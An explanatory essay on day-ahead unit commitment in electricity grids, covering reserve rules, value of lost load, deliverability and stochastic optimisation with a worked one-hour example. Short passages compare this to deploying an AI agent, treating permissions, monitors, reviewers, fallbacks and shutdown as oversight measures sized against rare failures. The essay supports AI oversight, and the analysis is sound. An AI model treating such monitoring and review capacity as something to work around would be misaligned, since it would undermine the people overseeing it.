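# What robust unit commitment in electricity grids teaches about operating AI under uncertainty

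## How grid operators schedule power plants a day ahead

Unit commitment is the task of choosing in advance which power plants will be on in each hour, at the lowest cost and within physical limits. Every day, grid operators make this choice for the following day, before they know how much electricity people will use, how strongly the wind will blow or which machines will break down. Switching on too few plants risks a blackout, and switching on too many wastes money. Researchers have developed several competing methods for handling this uncertainty. People who deploy AI systems have reason to study these methods, because they also run something that is useful every day but may on rare occasions fail badly, and they also decide much of their protection in advance.

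### Why supply must match demand at every moment

Storing electricity in large quantities is still expensive, so power plants must produce most of it at the instant customers use it. Grid operators gauge this balance by the frequency of the alternating current, which in North America is normally 60 hertz (cycles per second). The frequency rises when plants produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less.

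Small deviations in frequency occur all the time and do no harm. A large one can begin when a big plant suddenly drops out. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a handbook by the staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes what happens next. The heavy spinning turbines of the remaining plants give up some of their energy of motion, and this inertia slows the fall in frequency. Within a fraction of a second, governors, devices that sense the speed of each turbine shaft, let in more steam. Both happen before anyone in a control room can act. If frequency still drops extremely low, relays automatically disconnect groups of customers. This is one form of load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the system.

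Such a drastic step makes sense because low frequency can cause the frequency to fall further. The US Department of Energy's *How it Works* explains that below a safe frequency, vibration can permanently damage equipment, so many generators automatically disconnect from the grid. Each disconnection removes more supply and lowers the frequency again, until the whole grid may collapse. If it does, operators have to restore it using "black start" units, mostly hydroelectric and diesel plants that can start without outside power.

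### Why some plants need their orders a day ahead

Grid operators have to decide in advance which plants to run because many plants start slowly. The US Energy Information Administration's *About 25% of U.S. power plants can start up within an hour* (2020) reports how long plants take to go from a cold stop to full output. Most hydroelectric turbines need less than ten minutes, and combustion turbines, which resemble jet engines, are also quick. Steam plants take longer because they have to heat water until the steam reaches the right temperature and pressure. Most gas plants that combine a combustion turbine with a steam turbine need between one and 12 hours, while almost all nuclear plants and some coal plants need more than 12. Very slow plants are becoming rarer, and only 4% of the capacity that came online between 2010 and 2019 takes more than 12 hours to start.

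If a plant takes 12 hours to start and must be at full output at six in the evening, the operator has to order it to start by six in the morning, based on a forecast that will be half a day old by the evening. Papavasiliou writes in *Unit Commitment* that day-ahead operations take place 24 to 36 hours before real time, and that all power systems separate day-ahead scheduling from real-time dispatch.

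Operators fix only part of the schedule a day ahead. California's grid operator, CAISO, can give a binding day-ahead order to units with a long start-up time. Faster units are generally notified only that the day-ahead run has selected them, and the actual decision is made in the real-time market, closer to the hour, with timing that depends on how long each unit needs. For units that need more than 18 hours, an operator confirms each order by hand in a separate process. It is sensible to leave each decision open for as long as the machine allows, because every hour of waiting improves the forecast.

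### What operators can still do in real time

Once the day begins, operators adjust the output of the plants that are on. In New England, they recalculate this dispatch every five minutes (ISO-NE, *Unit Commitment and Dispatch*, 2024), drawing on the cheapest of the committed plants. They cannot use a slow-starting plant that nobody committed the day before, however cheap it would have been.

When a line fails or demand differs sharply from the forecast, operators start fast units and redispatch, which means raising the output of some plants and lowering that of others. In mid-September 2025, for example, there was a transmission emergency in the southern part of the area run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers much of the central United States. Operators manually changed the output of a nuclear unit and three other large units. MISO's independent market monitor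 judged their swift action key to avoiding load shedding (Potomac Economics, *IMM Quarterly Report Fall 2025*, 2025). It also found that the manual orders stayed in force long after the line had returned, at a cost of $800,000 in compensation to generators, and that a software fault had caused reserve shortages.

If redispatch is not enough, US operators go through three emergency levels, which the Department of Energy sets out. At level one, they call on all available supply regardless of cost. At level two, they cut off large industrial customers whose contracts allow it, and typically ask the public to save power. At level three, they order utilities to disconnect ordinary customers, usually in rotation for several hours at a time, while sparing hospitals and water treatment plants.

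MISO reached level two on September 2, 2026. According to *MISO hits the Price CAP $10,000*, from the data company Enverus, demand ran 4,300 to 5,700 megawatts (MW) above the day-ahead forecast in the second half of a hotter-than-expected day. Solar output fell from about 18,350 MW at midday to 137 MW in the evening. The solar decline was predictable, but the unexpected demand persisted into the hours when operators had the least generation left to turn up.

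Supply shortages very rarely reach level three. Denholm (2024), in *Top 10 Things To Know About Power Grid Reliability*, notes that the average US customer loses power for less than five hours a year, and that almost all outages start in local distribution lines, for example when a tree limb falls on a wire. The two largest supply failures of the preceding 20 years came in 2021 and 2022, when extreme cold disabled generating equipment of almost every type, gas plants most of all. In Texas in February 2021, the loss of plants lowered the grid's frequency, which caused further losses, and the grid operator had to order rotating power cuts over three days. Denholm adds that planners had not included this chain of events in their scenarios. Operators scheduling plants a day ahead must therefore guard against failures that have few precedents, some of which planners had not modeled.

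### The deterministic model

The simplest version of unit commitment treats the forecast as if it were certain, which is why engineers call it deterministic. Elgersma, Aardal and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Formulations for Unit Commitment with Different Levels of Details*, trace the first model to Garver in 1962 and give the constraints on a single plant in current notation. With simplified symbols and with line limits added, the problem reads:

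```
minimise
  Σg Σt [ NL(g)·u(g,t) + SU(g)·v(g,t) + SD(g)·w(g,t) ]   commitment cost
+ Σg Σt   C(g)·p(g,t)                                    dispatch cost

subject to, for every plant g, hour t and line l:

power balance      Σg p(g,t) = Σn D(n,t)

output limits      Pmin(g)·u(g,t) ≤ p(g,t) ≤ Pmax(g)·u(g,t)

ramp rates         p(g,t) − p(g,t−1) ≤ RU(g)·u(g,t−1) + PSU(g)·v(g,t)
                   p(g,t−1) − p(g,t) ≤ RD(g)·u(g,t) + PSD(g)·w(g,t)

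on/off status      u(g,t) − u(g,t−1) = v(g,t) − w(g,t)

minimum up time    v(g,t−UT(g)+1) + … + v(g,t) ≤ u(g,t)

minimum down time  w(g,t−DT(g)+1) + … + w(g,t) ≤ 1 − u(g,t)

line limits        −F(l) ≤ Σn H(l,n)·[ P(n,t) − D(n,t) ] ≤ F(l)

                   u, v, w are 0 or 1
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g, t, n, l | a plant; an hour; a node, where plants or customers connect to the grid; a transmission line |
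| Σ | sum over all plants (Σg), hours (Σt) or nodes (Σn) |
| u(g,t) | 1 if plant g is on in hour t, otherwise 0 |
| v(g,t), w(g,t) | 1 if plant g starts up (v) or shuts down (w) in hour t, otherwise 0 |
| p(g,t) | output of plant g in hour t, in MW |
| P(n,t) | total output of the plants at node n in hour t |
| D(n,t) | forecast demand at node n in hour t |
| NL(g) | cost per hour of having plant g on at all, whatever it produces |
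| SU(g), SD(g) | cost of one start-up; cost of one shut-down |
| C(g) | cost of producing one megawatt-hour (MWh) at plant g |
| Pmin(g), Pmax(g) | lowest and highest output of plant g while it is on |
| RU(g), RD(g) | the most that output can rise or fall from one hour to the next |
| PSU(g), PSD(g) | highest output in the hour of starting; highest output in the last hour before shutting down |
| UT(g), DT(g) | fewest consecutive hours that plant g must stay on; fewest that it must stay off |
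| F(l) | the most power that line l can carry |
| H(l,n) | flow on line l for each megawatt fed in at node n |

The output limits cause the main difficulty, because a thermal plant is either off or producing at least its minimum. An operator who needs 10 MW more may have to start a plant that cannot run below 80 MW. The ramp rates limit how much output can change from one hour to the next. A plant at 120 MW with an upward limit of 30 MW per hour can reach at most 150 MW in the next hour, even if its capacity is 300 MW. The left-hand side of the minimum up time constraint counts starts in the last UT hours, so if the plant has started in that period, it equals 1 and forces u to be 1 as well. A plant with a six-hour minimum that starts at five in the morning must therefore run until eleven, even in hours when its output isn't needed.

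This is a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear costs and constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It is slow to solve because there are so many of these variables. Vyas, Laird and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization models and algorithms for the Unit Commitment problem*, tested it on four networks, the largest of which had 1,181 generating units and so required 28,344 on-or-off decisions over 24 hours. On most runs with this network, commercial software hit the one-hour time limit, and the median gap between the cost of the best plan found and the lowest cost still possible was nearly 5%. Vyas and colleagues write that in practice the operator has about three hours for the whole day-ahead process and spends most of them checking data and analysing the network, which leaves 10 to 15 minutes for the solver. Making the on-or-off decisions one block of hours at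 a time roughly halved the median solving time in one formulation, but the median cost deviated by about 4% from the cost found by solving all the hours at once.

All of this work is for a single forecast. Elgersma and colleagues say that a model that allows for uncertainty would be ideal but even harder to solve. The deterministic model also leaves out reserve, the generating capacity that operators pay to stand ready in case demand or supply differs from the forecast.

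### First-stage decisions, recourse and the value of lost load

Some variables in the model become final before others. A first-stage decision is one the operator fixes before the uncertainty is resolved, such as switching on a slow plant. Recourse is what the operator can still do afterward, such as raising a plant's output or cutting off customers. The category can also depend on the plant, so u(g,t) is a first-stage decision for a nuclear plant but recourse for a combustion turbine that starts in ten minutes.

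It helps to write the whole problem in these terms. Let x stand for all first-stage decisions, K(x) for what they cost, d for the demand that actually occurs, and Q(x,d) for the cost of the cheapest recourse given both. The total cost of the day is then

```
K(x) + Q(x,d)
```

The deterministic model substitutes the forecast for d and picks the x that minimizes this sum. It doesn't penalize an x that would perform terribly if demand were 5% higher than forecast.

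For some combinations of x and d, the plants cannot satisfy the power balance, so the model above has no solution. A real operator would shed load. To represent this, modellers add a variable s(n,t), the demand left unserved at node n in hour t, to the supply side of the power balance and of the line flows. They charge an amount V, called the value of lost load, for each megawatt-hour of unserved demand. The higher V is, the more standby capacity a least-cost plan tends to contain.

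MISO has published how it arrived at its figure, and the derivation is instructive. Hansen (2024), in *Recent Shortage Pricing Efforts*, a presentation by a market design adviser at MISO, recounts that the operator set V at $3,500 per MWh in 2007. It took a median estimate of $1,470 for households and one of $15,250 for small service businesses, and weighted them 85 to 15. MISO's newer estimates for a one-hour outage are far higher:

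| Customers | Cost of a one-hour outage, per MWh |
|---|---|
| Households | $4,337 |
| Large commercial and industrial | $29,472 |
| Small commercial and industrial | $80,965 |
| Whole system, weighted | $36,889 |

MISO nevertheless proposed $10,000, which Hansen describes as a low-end estimate. The argument for this figure is that utilities often disconnect households first, and households lose the least per megawatt-hour. The same presentation uses $35,000 to price reserve shortages. To limit the financial risk to market participants, the proposal lowers V to $5,000 after four hours of load shedding and to $2,000 if the emergency continues over several days. US regulators approved the increase to $10,000 (RTO Insider, *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*, 2025).

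V is therefore partly a measurement and partly a policy choice, and the two are hard to separate. An operator could justify a value several times higher or, for households alone, less than half as high. Any plan meant to balance cost against blackouts is subject to the same uncertainty.

### A one-hour example

A very small system is enough to compare the methods for choosing x. It covers a single hour.

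| Item | Data |
|---|---|
| Plant A | 100 MW, already on |
| Forecast demand | 100 MW in total |
| Four districts | demand in each may exceed its forecast by up to 15 MW |
| Plant B | offers 50 MW for $1,500 |
| Plant C | offers 20 MW for $2,000 |
| Commitment | the operator must commit B and C the day before or do without them |
| Unserved energy | $10,000 per MWh |
| Fuel | ignored |

Let yB equal 1 if the operator commits plant B and 0 if not, and likewise yC for plant C. Let e1 to e4 be the amounts, each between 0 and 15 MW, by which the districts exceed their forecasts. Total demand then lies between 100 and 160 MW. Since the period is one hour, a shortfall of one megawatt means one megawatt-hour unserved, and the total cost is

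```
1,500·yB + 2,000·yC + 10,000·max(0, e1 + e2 + e3 + e4 − 50·yB − 20·yC)
```

The first two terms make up K(x), and the last is Q(x,d). The operator chooses yB and yC today and learns e1 to e4 tomorrow, when it can only run the plants that are already on and shed any load they can't meet. The model leaves out ramp rates, minimum running times and line limits. The data don't include probabilities or show whether demand in the four districts tends to rise together, so each method has to make its own assumptions about both.

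### The matching decision for an AI service

A company that deploys an AI agent, for example one that answers customers and can change their accounts, also makes many decisions before it knows exactly how many requests will arrive or what kind they will be. It decides which records the agent can open and alter, which filters and monitors run alongside it, and how many reviewers are on shift to check the actions that the monitors flag. Once requests arrive, the company's recourse is to refuse a request, hold it for a reviewer, hand it to a fallback (a safer and usually less capable option) or switch the service off. Some of the early choices resemble fast-start turbines because they can be changed quickly; an administrator can withdraw a permission within seconds. Review staff are more like a coal plant, because nobody can recruit and train a reviewer the same afternoon. The company also sets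 its own equivalent of the value of lost load, whether or not it writes one down. If it employs ten reviewers when it could afford twenty, it has put an implicit price on the failures that the other ten would have caught.

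## Fixed reserves and the rule that any one failure must be survivable

The traditional protection against a wrong forecast leaves the deterministic model almost unchanged. The operator requires a certain amount of reserve, and the solver finds the cheapest schedule that provides it. If r(g,t) is the reserve that plant g provides in hour t, and R(t) is the total that the operator requires, the model needs two more constraints:

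```
total reserve    Σg r(g,t) ≥ R(t)

headroom         p(g,t) + r(g,t) ≤ Pmax(g)·u(g,t)
```

The second constraint prevents the same megawatt from counting as both output and reserve. The schedule still uses a single forecast, so whatever the operator knows about the next day's uncertainty has to go into R(t).

### Kinds of reserve

Operators buy several kinds of reserve because a sudden imbalance calls for a response within seconds, followed by slower capacity that can take over. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, buys five products:

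| Product | Task |
|---|---|
| Regulation up, regulation down | correct small imbalances continuously |
| Responsive reserve | stops a sudden fall in frequency within seconds |
| Contingency reserve | reaches its promised output within ten minutes |
| Non-spinning reserve | does so within 30 minutes, and can come from plants that are off |

The Nordic countries have a similar sequence. *Refinement of Reliability Grid Codes in the Provision of Ancillary Services* (Herstad, Kazempour and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast product that responds when frequency falls below 49.9 or rises above 50.1 hertz, which happens for at most a few hours a day. Slower products then restore the frequency to normal.

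Spare capacity is only useful as reserve if the plant can reach it in time. Shukla, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Operational Reserve Margin Assessment from Risk-Constrained Unit Commitment States*, therefore count what running plants can add within five minutes:

```
Σg u(g,t) · min( Pmax(g) − p(g,t), 5·ramp(g) )
```

Here ramp(g) is in MW per minute. A plant that can raise its output by only 2 MW per minute has at most 10 MW of five-minute reserve, however much headroom it has. In a small test network, Shukla and colleagues found that installed capacity exceeded demand all day, but five-minute reserve fell short of the requirement around the afternoon peak. They had chosen the ramp rates and outages to produce such stress. In their larger simulation, with 462 generators, reserve remained sufficient in all five scenarios.

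### How operators set the amount

The N-1 rule requires that the system survive the loss of any single component. For generation, this means reserve must at least equal the largest single loss. If the biggest unit is producing 1,200 MW, the other plants must be able to replace all of it.

The rule also covers transmission lines. When a line fails, its power immediately moves to other lines and may overload them. Hedman, Singhal and Li (2016), in *Dynamic Reserve Policies for Market Management Systems*, give the check that operators build into unit commitment for the loss of line c:

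```
−E(l) ≤ f(l) + LODF(c,l)·f(c) ≤ E(l)
```

In this formula, f is the flow before the failure, LODF(c,l) is the share of line c's flow that moves to line l, and E(l) is the most line l can carry in an emergency. If line c fails while carrying 50 MW and 40% of that moves to line l, which already carries 60 MW, the flow on line l rises to 80 MW, so E(l) must be at least 80 MW.

Operators don't check every possible failure this way. Hedman and colleagues note that MISO's day-ahead process checked only some failures and used an approximate model of power flow. Market schedules therefore don't guarantee N-1 security, and operators correct them by hand afterward.

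Some operators size reserve as a share of demand instead. A 3% rule requires 1,500 MW when demand is 50,000 MW. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, has based its requirement on average forecast errors and outage rates (Dvorkin, Delikaraoglou and Morales, 2018, *Setting Reserve Requirements to Approximate the Efficiency of the Stochastic Dispatch*). An operator can also choose R(t) to cover a given percentage of forecast errors, such as 98%. Zhou, Botterud and Liu, in *Review on Stochastic Methods Applied to Power System Operations with Renewable Energy*, trace such calculations back to 1963 but found that the industry still made limited use of probabilistic methods in operations.

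N-1 does not guarantee that a system will survive two large failures at once, let alone the many that hit Texas in February 2021. The stricter N-K rule, which is already a form of robust optimisation, requires the system to survive any K losses. A small system may be unable to meet even N-1. In the one-hour example, replacing plant A would take 100 MW, but plants B and C can supply only 70 MW together. The example therefore ignores plant failures and considers only demand.

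### The operators' case for simple rules

A reserve rule is easy for a control room to follow and easy to audit, because anyone can check afterward whether 1,200 MW stood ready at six in the evening. A probability is harder to audit, since one evening isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster was right to give a shortage a 2% chance. The rule is also quick to compute because the solver handles only one forecast, which matters when the solver has only 10 to 15 minutes.

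The rule also puts a price on reserve, equal to the cost of the last megawatt needed to meet it. Hedman and colleagues count pricing and transparency among the main obstacles to stochastic optimisation, which chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost over weighted scenarios. Dvorkin and colleagues explain that a stochastic schedule sometimes runs an expensive plant in place of a cheaper one because the expensive plant is better placed to help if the forecast is wrong. Plant owners then recover their costs on average but can lose money in particular outcomes, so the operator would have to compensate them outside the market. Transparency matters because an owner who lost a sale could reasonably ask who chose the scenarios.

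These are good reasons to want a simple rule, but they don't show how much reserve to hold. *The Economics of Electricity Reliability* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Mansur, 2023) observes that many US markets rely on standardized reserve requirements, and concludes that new technology may lead to greater reliance on economic incentives.

### Pricing reserve by the chance of a shortage

A fixed requirement of 1,200 MW treats a shortfall of 1 MW the same as one of 500 MW, and puts no value on the 1,201st megawatt. An operating reserve demand curve gives each megawatt a value that falls as reserve becomes more plentiful. King explains in *Evolution and Value of the ERCOT Operating Reserve Demand Curve* that reserve is worth as much as the load shedding it helps avoid.

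The formula follows in two steps. Let R be the reserve available, e the unexpected need for power over one hour, and V the value of lost load. The expected cost of unserved energy is

```
V · E[ max(0, e − R) ]
```

One more megawatt of reserve saves V whenever e is greater than R and saves nothing otherwise. Its value is therefore

```
V · P(e > R)
```

With V at $5,000 per MWh, an extra megawatt of reserve is worth $500 if the chance of a shortage is 10%, and $50 if the chance is 1%. An operator who wants the lowest expected cost keeps buying reserve until the next megawatt costs more than it is worth.

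King illustrates the need for such a curve with the events of February 2, 2011, when ERCOT was still cutting off customers after midday even though prices had reached their cap in only some intervals. ERCOT introduced the curve in 2014 as an addition to the energy price. It treated the curve as an interim solution because it could not quickly build a market that chose energy and reserves together in real time.

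That market began on December 5, 2025, according to ERCOT's *RTC+B* (2025), a notice to traders. Texas now uses a separate demand curve for each reserve product. ERCOT's *RTC* (2025), the rule that governs them, derives the curves for all products except regulation down from one combined curve:

```
price(R) = V · [ 1 − Φ( (R − 3,000 − μ) / σ ) ]
```

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ and σ are its fitted mean and standard deviation. The 3,000 MW is the minimum reserve that ERCOT considers necessary to avoid a system-wide failure. For reserve within this minimum, the curves start at V for non-spinning reserve and rise to V plus $4,052 for regulation up. As King explains, the market therefore runs out of the slower products first and the fastest last. The data company Yes Energy reports that V also caps the resulting reserve prices, currently at $5,000.

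The probability in the bracket reflects policy as well as measurement. ERCOT shifted the distribution in 2019 and again in 2020 to raise prices and encourage investment. It fitted the new curve to prices calculated from a shifted distribution. V could also be far higher. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) estimated it at about $35,000 per MWh from a survey, and ERCOT recommended that figure for planning. Using it in the market would make every price on the combined curve seven times as high.

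In ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2025), generators objected instead that the curve approaches $0 at about 7,500 MW, the average amount of reserve ERCOT plans to hold. The market would then buy the full amount only when reserve was almost free, and ERCOT might have to order plants to turn on outside the market.

So far, reserve in Texas has been plentiful. *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (McDonald, 2026) reports that the old curve added an average of two cents per MWh in 2025, down from $7.46 in 2021, and that shortage pricing has been minimal since the redesign. McDonald, who directs the state's independent market monitor, attributes most of the surplus to new solar plants and batteries. ERCOT has nevertheless raised its reserve targets considerably since 2020. It also orders plants to run outside the market for thousands of plant-hours a year, compared with between 202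 and 613 a year from 2017 to 2020. McDonald argues that the targets are now well above the level that reduces the chance of load shedding, and that the excess depresses the energy prices that should attract investment.

ERCOT replies that wind and sun are intermittent and that batteries run down. McDonald answers that if these risks were serious, they would have caused shortages, but shortages have become rarer. This is good evidence about ordinary forecast errors but much weaker evidence about a storm like the one in February 2021, because a few quiet years would be likely even if such a storm remained possible. ERCOT became more cautious after that storm, much as Spain's grid operator has committed extra plants since the country's 2025 blackout.

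### The example with a 30 MW rule

In the one-hour example, plant A exactly covers the forecast of 100 MW. Suppose the operator requires 30 MW of reserve. Plant C offers only 20 MW, so the operator can meet the requirement with B alone for $1,500 or with B and C for $3,500. The operator commits B because it is cheaper.

This plan serves any demand up to 150 MW. If all four districts exceed their forecasts by the full 15 MW, demand reaches 160 MW and the operator sheds 10 MW, bringing the total cost to $101,500. The operator cannot tell from the rule how likely this shortfall is, or whether paying $2,000 for plant C to avoid it would have been worthwhile.

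Now suppose plant B can reach customers only through a line that carries 20 MW. B still counts as 50 MW of reserve, so the plan still satisfies the rule. But if demand exceeds the forecast by 30 MW, the increase the operator prepared for, only 20 MW arrives. The other 10 MW of demand goes unserved, at a cost of $100,000.

This problem is called reserve deliverability. The capacity exists, but the network cannot carry it to the customers who need it. If the operator counted only the 20 MW that can get through, it would also have to commit C and pay $3,500.

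### Making sure that reserve can arrive

Operators commonly divide the grid into zones and limit how much reserve one zone can count toward another's needs. Hedman and colleagues give the example of a line between two zones that has a 100 MW limit and already carries 50 MW. A cautious operator might plan to use only 75% of the limit, which leaves room for 25 MW of reserve from the other zone. Zones are a crude remedy, because lines inside a zone can also reach their limits.

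More recently, operators have begun adding deployment scenarios to the day-ahead problem. Each scenario specifies where forecast errors occur, and the schedule must contain reserve that can reach those places without overloading a line. In the example, a scenario with 30 MW of extra demand would have exposed the problem with plant B.

The difficulty is choosing the scenarios. Operators typically use a few extreme ones in which all errors go in the same direction. In *Constructing Deployment Scenarios for Reserve Deliverability via Adaptive Robust Optimization*, Van Caelenberg, Stratigakos and Spyrou (2026) instead use an algorithm to search for them. It finds the cheapest schedule, looks for the pattern of errors that would damage it most, adds that pattern as a scenario and solves again. It stops when it finds no further damaging patterns or reaches ten scenarios.

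They simulated a year on a test network with 73 nodes, 120 lines and 60 wind and solar plants. These are the results when they sized reserve to cover 95% of total forecast errors, counting only periods in which the errors stayed within the planned range:

| Method | Average day-ahead cost per hour | Periods with undeliverable reserve |
|---|---|---|
| System-wide requirement only | $68,240 | 16.9% |
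| Two industry-style scenarios | $69,660 | 2.4% |
| Constructed scenarios | $82,510 | 0.15% |

The two simple scenarios removed most of the problem and cost 2% more. The constructed scenarios removed nearly all of it but cost 21% more than the system-wide rule. They often combined too much wind at one node with too little at another, which can overload the lines between the two nodes even when the total error is modest.

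The value of lost load determines whether the last step is worth its price. Van Caelenberg and colleagues set a penalty of $1,000 for each megawatt-hour by which the real-time schedule broke a limit. Their average penalties imply that the constructed scenarios cost about $14,000 more than the simple scenarios for each megawatt-hour of violation avoided. That is between the $10,000 per megawatt-hour at which MISO prices lost load and its system-wide estimate of $36,889. The comparison is rough because some of these violations are overloaded lines, which wouldn't necessarily require load shedding.

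The study's results also depend heavily on the forecasts. The planned range was supposed to cover 95% of total errors, but it did so in only 76% of periods. In the remaining periods, reserve was undeliverable 52% of the time with the simple scenarios and 40% of the time with the constructed ones. The model also leaves out on-or-off decisions, so it doesn't show whether committing different plants would have been cheaper.

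### Treating the reliability threshold as a choice

Reserve can also fail because the supplier doesn't have the capacity it sold. Denmark's grid operator, Energinet, lets wind farms and groups of electric cars sell reserve if the capacity they offer is available at least 90% of the time. Energinet checks this over a rolling three-month period. Herstad and colleagues point out that Energinet set the 90% threshold by convention, and they calculate the threshold that would minimize cost.

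The model has two levels. At the upper level, the operator picks a threshold between 80% and 100% to minimize the cost of buying reserve plus penalties for expected shortfalls. At the lower level, suppliers respond and the market buys the cheapest offers. One wind farm and one group of electric cars represent all suppliers of their kind, and each offers as much as the threshold allows. A conventional generator can offer its full capacity, but at a higher price. A stricter threshold shrinks the offers from wind and cars, so the operator must buy more from the conventional generator.

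Herstad and colleagues applied the model to 24 hours of the fast Nordic reserve product, using charging data from 1,400 Danish homes and simulated wind forecasts. In their main case, the cheapest threshold was 84%. Choosing the best single threshold reduced costs by up to 14.5% compared with the fixed 90%, depending on how heavily they penalized shortfalls. Letting the threshold vary by hour saved a further 0.6% to 2.4%. Ruling out system-level shortfalls, instead of tolerating them in 10% of scenarios, raised costs by about 18%.

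The 14.5% saving comes from a model that uses assumed prices, because actual bids are confidential, so it is not a forecast of what Denmark would save. In a sample hour, conventional reserve costs €100 per MW while wind costs between €10 and €30, and a gap that large favors a looser threshold. The gain from hourly thresholds is even less certain, because the approximation used to solve the model can understate costs by up to 4%. Even so, a round number like 90% implies a judgment about how much a shortfall matters compared with the cost of preventing it, and Energinet could make that judgment explicit.

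### Changing the rule instead of the optimisation

Defenders of reserve rules can accept most of these criticisms and reply that operators should improve the rules, for example by letting the requirement vary from day to day. ERCOT (2025) set its hourly requirement for non-spinning reserve 100 to 1,038 MW higher for December 2025 than for November, because demand net of wind and solar has been harder to forecast in December. This change required only a new value of R(t) in the day-ahead model.

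Reserve rules can also account for location. Hedman and colleagues simulated many failures in advance to estimate how much each plant's reserve would contribute after each one. They then used these estimates as fixed coefficients in the line limits, so the day-ahead problem did not have to include the scenarios. On a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, every run took 88 to 126 seconds, whether it used the new rule or conventional zones. The new rule reduced total costs, including those of later manual corrections. But the coefficients may not suit a day unlike those in the simulations, and Hedman and colleagues called for more testing of this. Research on New England's grid has also compared robust optimisation with adjusted reserve requirements.

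Dvorkin and colleagues went further and calculated the reserve requirements that would minimize expected cost in a European-style market, where operators buy reserve before energy. They tested them on a three-zone network with 100 wind scenarios. At the highest level of wind power, the daily costs were:

| Way of setting reserve | Expected daily cost |
|---|---|
| Cover 90% of wind outcomes | $1,550,700 |
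| Cover 98% of wind outcomes | $1,482,300 |
| Calculated requirements | $1,446,000 |
| Full stochastic optimisation | $1,402,800 |

The calculated requirements closed about 71% of the gap between the 90% rule and full stochastic optimisation, but only 46% of the gap under the 98% rule, so much of the benefit came from simply holding more reserve. Savings ranged from 0.6% to 7.2% across all levels of wind power, and fell to between 0.5% and 1.6% once the model included start-up costs, minimum output and ramp limits.

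Market participants would still see an ordinary requirement in megawatts, with the usual prices. But calculating that requirement took 32 to 59 minutes and needed the same scenarios and probabilities as stochastic optimisation. An auditor could easily check that the operator had bought the required reserve, but would have to examine the scenarios to judge whether the requirement was sensible.

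## Minimising expected cost across many scenarios

An operator who has a set of scenarios and their probabilities can use stochastic optimisation to put them directly into the scheduling problem, without first turning them into a reserve requirement. *A stochastic model for the unit commitment problem* (Takriti, Birge and Long, 1996) does this for uncertain demand and reports significant savings over the deterministic model.

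### The two-stage formula

In the deterministic model, the operator minimizes K(x) + Q(x,d) for a single forecast d. The stochastic version replaces the second term with an average over scenarios:

```
minimise over x    K(x) + Σs π(s)·Q(x, d(s))
```

Here d(s) is demand in scenario s, and π(s) is the probability of that scenario. The first-stage decisions x are the same in every scenario, but the recourse can differ, so each scenario has its own plant outputs and load shedding.

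The formula doesn't need a separate reserve requirement, because the cheapest plan already includes spare capacity if high demand is likely enough and shortages are expensive enough. The line limits also apply in every scenario, so the model doesn't count capacity that can't reach customers.

The drawback is that the model grows with the number of scenarios. For the network with 1,181 generating units, the number of on-or-off decisions is fixed at 28,344, but each scenario adds 28,344 output variables. With 200 scenarios, there are about 5.7 million output variables.

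### The example with probabilities

Suppose that in the one-hour example, demand exceeds the forecast by 30 MW with a probability of 1% and by 60 MW with a probability of 0.01%. Otherwise it matches the forecast. With unserved energy at $10,000 per MWh, the expected costs are:

| Plan | Cost of plants | Expected loss, 30 MW excess | Expected loss, 60 MW excess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra plant | $0 | $3,000 | $60 | $3,060 |
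| C only | $2,000 | $1,000 | $40 | $3,040 |
| B only | $1,500 | $0 | $10 | $1,510 |
| B and C | $3,500 | $0 | $0 | $3,500 |

The operator commits plant B alone, as under the 30 MW reserve rule, but now knows that B is worth its price only as long as the chance of a 30 MW excess is above about 0.5%.

The table also contains the main argument for stochastic optimisation. Adding plant C to B would cost $2,000 and reduce the expected loss by only $10. An operator who insisted on covering every possible level of demand would add C anyway. Weighing each outcome by its likelihood avoids overpaying to guard against unlikely ones, so the operator can spend the money where it prevents more harm.

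### When any shortage causes a blackout

So far, the example has assumed that a shortage of 10 MW costs ten times as much as a shortage of 1 MW. This is reasonable if the operator can disconnect a few customers in an orderly way. It is wrong if a shortage starts a chain of plant failures that brings down the whole grid. Suppose that any shortage, however small, causes a blackout costing $50 million:

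| Plan | Chance of a blackout | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No extra plant | 1.01% | $505,000 |
| C only | 1.01% | $507,000 |
| B only | 0.01% | $6,500 |
| B and C | 0% | $3,500 |

The operator now commits both plants. The probabilities haven't changed, but with B alone, the loss from a 60 MW excess has risen from $100,000 to $50 million. This raises the expected loss from $10 to $5,000, which is more than the $2,000 that C costs. At a probability of 0.01%, committing C is worthwhile whenever it prevents a loss greater than $20 million.

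Minimizing expected cost can thus justify spending heavily to guard against rare disasters. But the decision depends on multiplying a very small probability by a very large cost, and the operator may not know either well. If the chance of a 60 MW excess were below 0.004%, B alone would again be cheaper. For a given hour of the day, a 0.01% chance means one such event every 27 years on average, and a 0.004% chance means one every 68 years. Twenty years of records without such an event would be consistent with both. For rare AI failures, it is an open question whether anyone can estimate the probability at all.

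### Generating scenarios

A real scenario describes a whole day at many locations. *Unit Commitment for Systems with Significant Wind Penetration*, a study of the Irish grid by Tuohy, Meibom and colleagues, simulates errors in wind forecasts with a statistical model in which each error depends partly on earlier ones. *Stochastic Look-Ahead Commitment*, by Knueven, Faqiry and colleagues (2023), describes a prototype for MISO that uses probabilistic forecasts for wind farms, for demand in 37 local areas and for trade with neighboring grids. These forecasts preserve the correlations between places and hours. Correlations matter because a 60 MW excess in the example requires all four districts to reach their maximum at once, which is far more likely if the same heat wave affects them all.

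There are infinitely many possible days, so modelers draw N random scenarios and give each a weight of 1/N. This is called sample average approximation:

```
minimise over x    K(x) + (1/N)·Σi Q(x, d(i))
```

As N grows, the average approaches the true expected cost. But rare events make the approximation poor for any N that a solver can handle. If an operator draws 200 scenarios in the example, there is a 98% chance that none of them contains the 60 MW excess. The solver's plan then includes B at most, even if a shortage would cause a $50 million blackout. If the 60 MW excess appears once, its weight is 1/200, which is 50 times its true probability. There is a 13% chance that the sample contains no excess of either size, in which case the plan includes no extra plant.

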